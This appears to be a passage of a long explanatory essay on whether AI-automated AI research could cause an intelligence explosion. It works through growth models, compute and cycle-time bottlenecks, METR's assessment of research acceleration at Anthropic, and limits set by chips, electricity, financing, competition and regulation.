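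In the table, A starts at 1 and δ × C^λ is 1 per year. An exponent of 1.1 could come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5.

| Time | Exponent 0.9 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 years | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

With an exponent of 0.9, the first doubling takes 8.6 months and each later one takes 7% longer than the one before. With an exponent of 1.1, the first takes 8 months and each later one takes 7% less time than the one before. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 8 months from 8.6, yet the higher exponent leads to a singularity in year ten, while the lower one leads to a thousandfold gain by then, which is still far from a plateau.

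The model also describes efficiency, not intelligence, and Ord points out that it therefore predicts an explosion of labour. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research time to make themselves more intelligent. But even unlimited labour might not help much in fields where nobody has a good way to score the results.

Estimates of r are not always comparable, because researchers define it differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, which in this model is λ/β. Growth is explosive when r is above 1 under either definition, but if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 1.3 for Ord and 2 for Eth and Davidson.

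### How much harder ideas get

The best-known evidence on β comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who studied fields from agriculture to semiconductors. They found that steady growth in these fields needs an ever-larger research effort, a result cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Thorstad and other sceptics treat this as a reason to doubt an explosion.

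The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion, because ideas can become much harder to find without becoming hard enough to stop a feedback loop. Between 1971 and 2014, companies had to increase their research effort about eighteenfold to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Effort therefore doubled about 4.2 times while the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times, or about five times per doubling of effort, so λ was about five times β. If chips could have done all the research that improved them, this equation would have predicted an explosion. They could not, and chip makers also needed increasingly expensive factories, which the equation leaves out.

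Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given ability has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. For software as a whole, they settle on a doubling time of 6 months, or a fourfold improvement each year.

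In the model, that would be fast enough for an explosion if research effort was growing less than fourfold a year. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that its growth was probably below that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report slower progress for one kind of software improvement. They found that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an explosion would require effort to grow less than 2.5-fold a year.

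Both comparisons attribute all the progress to people. But AI companies also used far more compute for experiments during those years. If much of the progress came from the extra compute, people contributed less than the estimates assume, and λ would be lower. Not all software improves this quickly, either. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of the types had barely improved on very large problems in decades.

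### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

AI systems that do research need computing power for their experiments as well as to run. If efficiency improves a hundredfold while the supply of chips stays fixed, a company can run 100 times as many of these systems, but they will have to share the same machines for experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula that gives the two inputs equal weight,

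research output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, K is compute for experiments and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The table holds K at 1 and shows how far output rises as labour increases.

| Research labour | Hard to substitute (σ = 0.5) | In between (σ = 1) | Easy to substitute (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550 |

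Output has a ceiling when σ is below 1, but not when σ is 1 or higher. In the first column, even infinitely many researchers could only double output, so a loop driven by software alone would soon stall.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the basic version of their model, labour could easily replace compute, but when they allowed for the fact that experiments on the largest models keep getting bigger, it could hardly replace compute at all.

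The dispute therefore depends partly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. That helps if a discovery made on a small model also works on a large one. If companies have to test each important idea near full scale, they will use better algorithms to build more ambitious full-scale models, and a typical experiment may never need less computing.

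Cunningham and colleagues consider several possible bottlenecks besides compute for experiments: data, compute for training and running models, and human judgment about which ideas are worth trying. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why a singularity also needs shorter cycles

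Researchers have to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute to the next one. The growth equation omits this delay, and Ord shows that including it changes the conditions for a singularity.

If the rate of improvement equals A², the smooth equation takes A from 1 to infinity in one year. If A instead improves only once a year, by A² each time, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can finish before a given date, so A stays finite under any formula that gives finite gains per cycle.

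A can become infinite only if the cycles shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited period. Cycles of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on would all fit into four years, so A could become infinite even if each cycle added only 1 to it. Cycles of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can shorten cycles indefinitely. An AI system may need only seconds to redesign the software tools around a model, but these changes soon stop helping if the model stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a replacement for today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

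Suppose the first cycle takes six months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last. If cycles could keep shrinking forever, infinitely many would finish within five years. If no cycle could take less than a month, they would stop shrinking after 17 rounds, a little over four years in. If every cycle doubled efficiency, efficiency would then grow exponentially, by about 4,000-fold a year, until it met some other limit.

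Ord therefore expects that an intelligence explosion, if one occurs, would accelerate while cycles shortened, continue for a time at a fast exponential rate, and then flatten. Accelerating growth is much easier to achieve than a singularity. For example, if A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year without approaching a vertical line on the graph. Ord's argument counts strongly against a singularity in the mathematical sense but does little to rule out the popular kind, because a steady tenfold speed-up would still bring ten years of progress each year.

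### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

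METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
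| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and implies that the last year brought about two years of progress at the earlier pace. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

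The result depends partly on including unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and argues that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models could explain the data on public models alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted the data well. Progress would still have accelerated, but by less, and part of the gain would have come from a one-off increase in model size.

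METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this guess to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but thought that factors other than AI had influenced its start in late 2025.

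One of those factors may have been reasoning training, which nostalgebraist suspects gave Anthropic the same one-off gain that OpenAI got from it a year earlier. When OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, coding agents were too weak for anyone to credit them with the speedup. Reasoning training is a serious alternative to METR's explanation.

METR may have seen evidence that answers the objection, but the public cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both necessary for applying the growth equation. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed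 that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately considered an overall speedup above 2 plausible, although its central estimate was slightly below 2 and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

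### How much faster the researchers work

To double the overall speed of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI progress normally comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms account for half of it and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

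She then assumes that research output depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, as in the middle column of the substitution table. If compute for experiments stays fixed, tripling output takes nine times the labour, so the range becomes four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so the extra labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and she arrives at roughly ten times.

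This would be like letting every researcher do ten days of work each calendar day, which is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is encouraging but weak confirmation, since that estimate could easily have been fourfold and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

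Figures on code give a more modest lower bound. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, tried several economic models and found that all of them implied that coding agents alone at least double researchers' effective output. This estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, most of the increase disappears. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

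Cotra observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote the AI 2027 scenario, now think that AI researchers that could replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the probability of an acceleration as large as METR's figures imply below 4%. METR's report was the biggest reason they changed their forecast, so these forecasts are not independent evidence that its estimate is right.

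### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A company can improve its models twice as fast and still depend on a growing supply of chips, money and staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if all outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They split the feedback into links. Better algorithms raise AI capability, and greater capability helps AI systems find still better ones. Each link has an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities to get the strength of this loop, then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. That effect is usually less than proportional because ideas get harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1.

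Using the Epoch index, they calculate that each one-point gain in capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. From engineers' reported gains, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that would multiply research productivity by about 3.3 annually, compared with 7 at the 15% threshold. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but has been getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

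Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model from Cunningham and colleagues' institute, but on their own figures the effect of capability on research would need to be only about 1.6 times stronger. The disagreement therefore seems to be mainly about the model's inputs.

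Naam doubts that benchmark gains carry over to real work, or that many more agents bring much more progress. He also argues that companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the same pace of progress. These are good reasons to think estimates based on engineers' reports are too high. METR's result applies only to well-specified tasks, so it does not refute his arguments.

However, Naam published his essay in September, and his case rested partly on the absence of any sign of runaway acceleration. METR's November figures weaken that part, though one period of faster progress does not amount to runaway acceleration. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he may be doing the same, and that better data could change his view. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, wrote in an introduction that it was cogent but rested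 on many assumptions, and called himself agnostic.

A loop below the threshold can still be powerful. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so AI-run research cannot sustain acceleration with fixed compute. Each doubling of the number of human researchers would eventually bring 0.75 doublings of software efficiency. If AI did the research, each doubling of compute would eventually bring three, because better software also lets the same compute run more AI researchers. Progress would slow only if compute stopped growing. Naam himself expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that debates about AI safety should focus so heavily on an explosion.

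The quality of AI-run research may matter more than the quantity. For example, in the experiment Salvaggio cites on unpublished papers, agents did not start over when an approach had clearly failed.

METR found a similar limit at Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". If people still have to choose the direction and notice dead ends, extra AI labour will bring smaller and smaller gains. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic makes the more limited claim in *When AI builds itself* that an AI system able to design its successor alone is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions expect.

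### Measurements that would decide the matter

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord also asks for the length of each cycle, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. The table shows how such data could distinguish between the competing views.

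| Measurement | Result that favours acceleration | Result that favours fading |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per point of capability | It rises well above 15% | It stays near 9% or falls |
| Research output when AI labour grows but compute for experiments does not | It keeps rising | It soon levels off |
| Time from one model generation to the next | It keeps shrinking | It settles at several months |
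| Important advances that AI makes without human direction | They become common | People still choose nearly all the promising ideas |

Companies could learn most about the compute bottleneck by randomly assigning research teams to receive more AI agents, more compute for testing ideas, or both. Historical data cannot separate the two effects as well, because the leading companies increased their staff and compute at the same time.

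The choice of measure would also affect the answer. Ord notes that a time horizon could become infinite because a model was perfectly reliable at one kind of task, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. Narrow gains would be harder to mistake for general progress in an outside test of research on new questions, particularly if evaluators repeated the test with each generation of models and kept the budget for experiments the same.

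Even accurate measurements could not prove that a singularity was coming, because that depends on how returns and cycle times behave far beyond the range anyone has observed. But they could show sooner whether the feedback from AI-run research was outpacing diminishing returns within the measured range. It would be if AI systems kept raising the percentage rate of improvement for several generations without faster growth in chips or staff, but not if the rate fell back whenever those inputs stopped growing.

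## Can the growth be paid for, powered and permitted?

AI systems that do research still need chips, electricity and someone willing to pay for both. Companies have kept up the recent pace of progress partly by spending far more on computing power every year. They cannot do this forever, and governments could stop them sooner. How much progress would continue depends on which input stops growing.

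### What is left if spending levels off

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, the product of a 1.5-fold gain from better chips, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms. The table shows what happens if some of these gains stop.

| What keeps growing | Growth each year | Growth over five years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
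| Chips, spending and algorithms | 11.25-fold | 180,000-fold | 2.9 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 1,850-fold | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 243-fold | 6.3 years |
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | 7.6-fold | 17 years |

In the second row, companies spend the same amount every year. After five years, they would have 1,850 times the effective compute they started with, about a hundredth of what rising budgets would have bought. If each tenfold increase still added about 14 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the index would rise by about 9 points a year.

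The slowdown could be worse than that, because spending also affects progress in algorithms and chips. Developers test new algorithms on the chips their budgets buy, and chip makers pay for research out of growing sales. The slowdown could also be milder. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would bring growth without extra spending to ninefold a year.

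### Why scaling needs repeated doublings in efficiency

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, separates the compute in a scaling law from the resources that supply it. The law counts what Lu calls logical compute, the operations that a plain version of the model would need, with every parameter active and all arithmetic at the same precision. The electricity bill also depends on efficiency:

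energy = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency rises when chips improve, developers store numbers with fewer digits, a model activates only part of its network for each token, or better software reduces the time chips sit idle. These gains make each further increase in scale cheaper without changing the scaling law.

With the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, or 5.6 doublings. A developer with a fixed budget and fixed efficiency would need 49 years' worth of today's compute for the first halving and about 2,400 years' worth for the second. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, the rate Lu cites for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019, each halving would take about 7.5 years, even though each requires 49 times as much compute as the one before. At 4.5-fold a year, the rate in the table's second row, each halving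 would take 2.6 years.

Lu's model slightly overestimates the compute available for training, because it adds up every year's compute as if a single training run continued throughout. If efficiency doubles every two years, that total reaches about 90 times the starting amount after a decade. A developer who starts a new run each year would have only the last year's compute, or 32 times the starting amount.

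Lu concludes that the doublings "are required". That is right in the long run, but bigger budgets can replace them for a while and have supplied much of the growth in recent years. Needing the doublings also doesn't guarantee them. Some sources of efficiency have clear limits. If chips spend 40% of their capacity on useful work, perfect software could add only 1.3 doublings. Shrinking numbers from 16 binary digits to four gives roughly two more, and numbers can't shrink below one digit.

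### Training runs and the chips behind them

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI estimates such costs by multiplying the hours of chip time a run needs by the hourly rent. Its calculation uses a chip that peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If such chips ran at 40% of peak and cost $2 an hour, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations would cost about $700 million.

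That is a small part of what leading companies spend. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A company with that budget could do a much larger training run by taking chips from experiments or customers, but only once.

Developers have also scaled up by training for longer, which contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, as Epoch AI calculates. This cannot continue, because a company that starts a very long run would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. If a run must finish on a fixed date and cannot use improvements made after it starts, its effective compute is proportional to

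d × e^(−g × d)

where d is its length in years and g is the natural logarithm of yearly growth in effective compute. The best length is 1/g. With 11.25-fold growth that is about five months, and with 4.5-fold growth about eight. Epoch AI thinks that an end to longer runs could slow the growth of training compute after 2027 unless developers use more chips at once.

AI companies may have trouble getting enough chips. Almost all advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production. The designers could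 get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they already had nearly all the memory and packaging, so increasing the supply of those requires new factories. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reports that Micron, a memory maker, has sold all the high-bandwidth memory it will make through 2026.

By March 2026 processors were scarce too. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes shortages of TSMC's advanced silicon wafers and rising rents even for chips almost two generations old. Rising rents are evidence against a plateau caused by lack of demand, but they also mean that some of the extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more compute.

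Faster processors help less when they have to wait for data. If a chip spends half its time calculating and half waiting for memory or other chips, doubling its calculating speed makes the whole job only a third faster. Genewein and colleagues warn that such delays could dominate as models grow, unless engineers find new ways to connect chips.

### Electricity

Amazon runs the largest AI data centre in November 2026 for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is about 2.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months,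 or about 3.3-fold a year. The gap between the two growth rates matches the 40% yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware.

Epoch AI and the power research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates up-front costs of $38 billion per gigawatt, so the machines and buildings for one such run would cost $150 billion to $600 billion, though the owner could use them for other work afterwards.

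Larger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts that will take four to five years to build. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. These delays haven't yet stopped the records from rising, but they force companies to commit money before they know whether the previous increase in scale was worth it.

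Epoch AI considers power less of a bottleneck than many people think. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against superintelligence, makes a more basic argument. Its page *But won't we run out of data* points out that a person runs on about 100 watts, so general intelligence does not inherently need a power station. The New Carlisle data center can draw as much power as ten million human bodies. The comparison shows that enormous improvements in efficiency are physically possible, but not how soon engineers will find them, and progress could plateau for a long time if the search is slow.

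### The debt behind the data centres

The hyperscalers, the companies that own the biggest data centres, expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but even that would not meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In June Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use up savings.

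In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

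Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' total debts and commitments exceed $4 trillion, including leases and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets. The Bank thinks these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. It also thinks the boom may be raising interest rates worldwide, which would make the next round of building more expensive.

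In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's building plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. This is compatible with the Bank's assessment, because Epoch AI asked whether companies can raise the money now, while the Bank asked what happens if lenders change their minds. Lenders have some reason for confidence so far, since Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but revenue has to keep growing roughly as fast as costs.

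### How long the pace can last

Epoch AI judged in *AI in 2030* (2025) that exponential growth in compute, investment and power would probably continue until 2030. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why frontier labs can expand their compute more easily in the next few years than afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

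To keep quadrupling, the whole industry would then have to more than double its investment every year. Epoch AI takes $1 trillion in 2027 as a possible starting point, which is almost 1% of the world's yearly output. Four doublings would bring that to $16 trillion in 2031, or almost 16% of today's output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't predict a sudden stop, because even constant investment adds chips every year and developers can keep training new models on the chips they have.

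Growth may already be slowing. New AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that this growth is slowing further. However, the further slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that funding cannot sustain the pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. That date is plausible for raw compute, since the table gives 17 years for a thousandfold gain from better chips alone, but it is too pessimistic for effective compute if algorithms keep improving. In all these forecasts, the current rate of investment must slow around the end of the decade unless AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion.

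### Does competition make the outcome inevitable?

Vinge and Kurzweil argued that rivalry would defeat any attempt to hold back superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar theory from political science, in which states that adopt powerful technologies survive and expand while those that refuse lose influence, whatever the effect on human welfare. They think strict rules in one country may drive developers to another, and call coordinated global regulation an "elusive, perhaps unrealistic" target.

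Governments and companies may spend more because of competition, but the supply of chips still limits what they can build. For now, very few builders compete at the largest scale. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. One site doesn't measure a whole country's capacity, but the gap suggests that if the leaders paused, others would not immediately overtake them. The dependence on TSMC also gives governments a place to apply controls, and a gigawatt data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks such sites with satellite images and building permits.

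These advantages would not last. A rival starting with 7% of the leader's present compute would reach the leader's present level in just over a year if its effective compute grew 11.25-fold annually, or in just under two years at 4.5-fold. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on compute. After five years of threefold annual gains, a developer within the limit could train a model that would take 243 times the limit to train today. If the gains were 4.5-fold a year, the cost of matching a $700 million training run would fall below $400,000 over the same period. An agreement among a few companies could therefore delay dangerous models, but a lasting halt would have to cover far more people and tighten its limits regularly.

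Whether rivals would want to stop depends on how they see the danger. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, a disaster at −9 and a joint halt at 0. If its rival has already stopped, continuing makes sense only if the government puts the chance of disaster below 10%. If both sides put it higher, they prefer a joint halt, and each needs proof that the other has stopped. If both think the danger is small, or would cheat even on a rival who stopped, the argument from competition is much stronger.

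States have sometimes agreed on limits in the middle of an arms race. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, though they continued testing underground. That precedent counts against the claim that rivals can never restrain themselves, but it also shows that an arms race can continue under a partial ban.

### Laws, promises and waiting periods

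Genewein and colleagues cite research in which the public favoured regulating AI even when told that this would slow its benefits. They expect a serious accident to strengthen that support. Among existing measures, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is legally binding. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to take extra steps, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, but does not cap the size of a training run. The declaration that governments signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023 was voluntary, and companies' own scaling policies are too. In these policies, companies promise extra safeguards or a pause if a model becomes too dangerous, but a company can rewrite its policy under pressure from a competitor.

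Even binding rules can be reversed. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A court order can force a company to stop, but only within the court's jurisdiction and until a higher court or a new law overturns it.

A law could also require developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. The effect would depend on how fast AI was already improving itself. If each generation doubled efficiency and took six months, a three-month wait would reduce the yearly efficiency gain from fourfold to about 2.5-fold. If generations took only one month, the same wait would reduce it from about 4,000-fold to eightfold. A waiting period would therefore have little effect while progress was slow and the most effect during an intelligence explosion.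 It would fail if developers could avoid it by calling each new model an update, or if an important competitor refused to wait.

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would delay advances in medicine, climate science and productivity. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. A safety test that cost $10 million would hardly affect a company spending $40 billion a year on compute, but it could ruin a start-up. That is a good argument for exempting small developers, but a weaker one against rules that apply only to the largest training runs, because those rules restrict the leading companies.

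### What a halt would show about superintelligence

The strongest evidence that scaling cannot reach superintelligence would be several years in which effective compute kept growing but capability did not. If compute stopped growing instead, what that showed about scaling would depend on why it stopped.

If power, memory or chip-making technology reached a physical limit, the current method could not go further at its current efficiency. If the best models were still far below superintelligence at that point, the limit would be good evidence against reaching it with today's kind of hardware. It would be weak evidence against reaching it with designs closer to the brain's efficiency, and better algorithms could still raise capability on existing machines.

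A loss of funding would show that investors no longer expected the next increase in scale to pay for itself soon enough. They might be right about the technology, or they might be reacting to high interest rates, cheap competitors or a stock-market crash. Superintelligence could be technically achievable and still cost more than anyone would lend. The data centres would still be there if their owners went bankrupt, and anyone who bought them cheaply could resume training.

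A decision to stop would not be evidence of a technical limit. People might even stop because they believed that superintelligence was close. If a treaty kept every developer below a certain level for fifty years, that would show that superintelligence had not been inevitable in that period, but not whether anyone could have built it.
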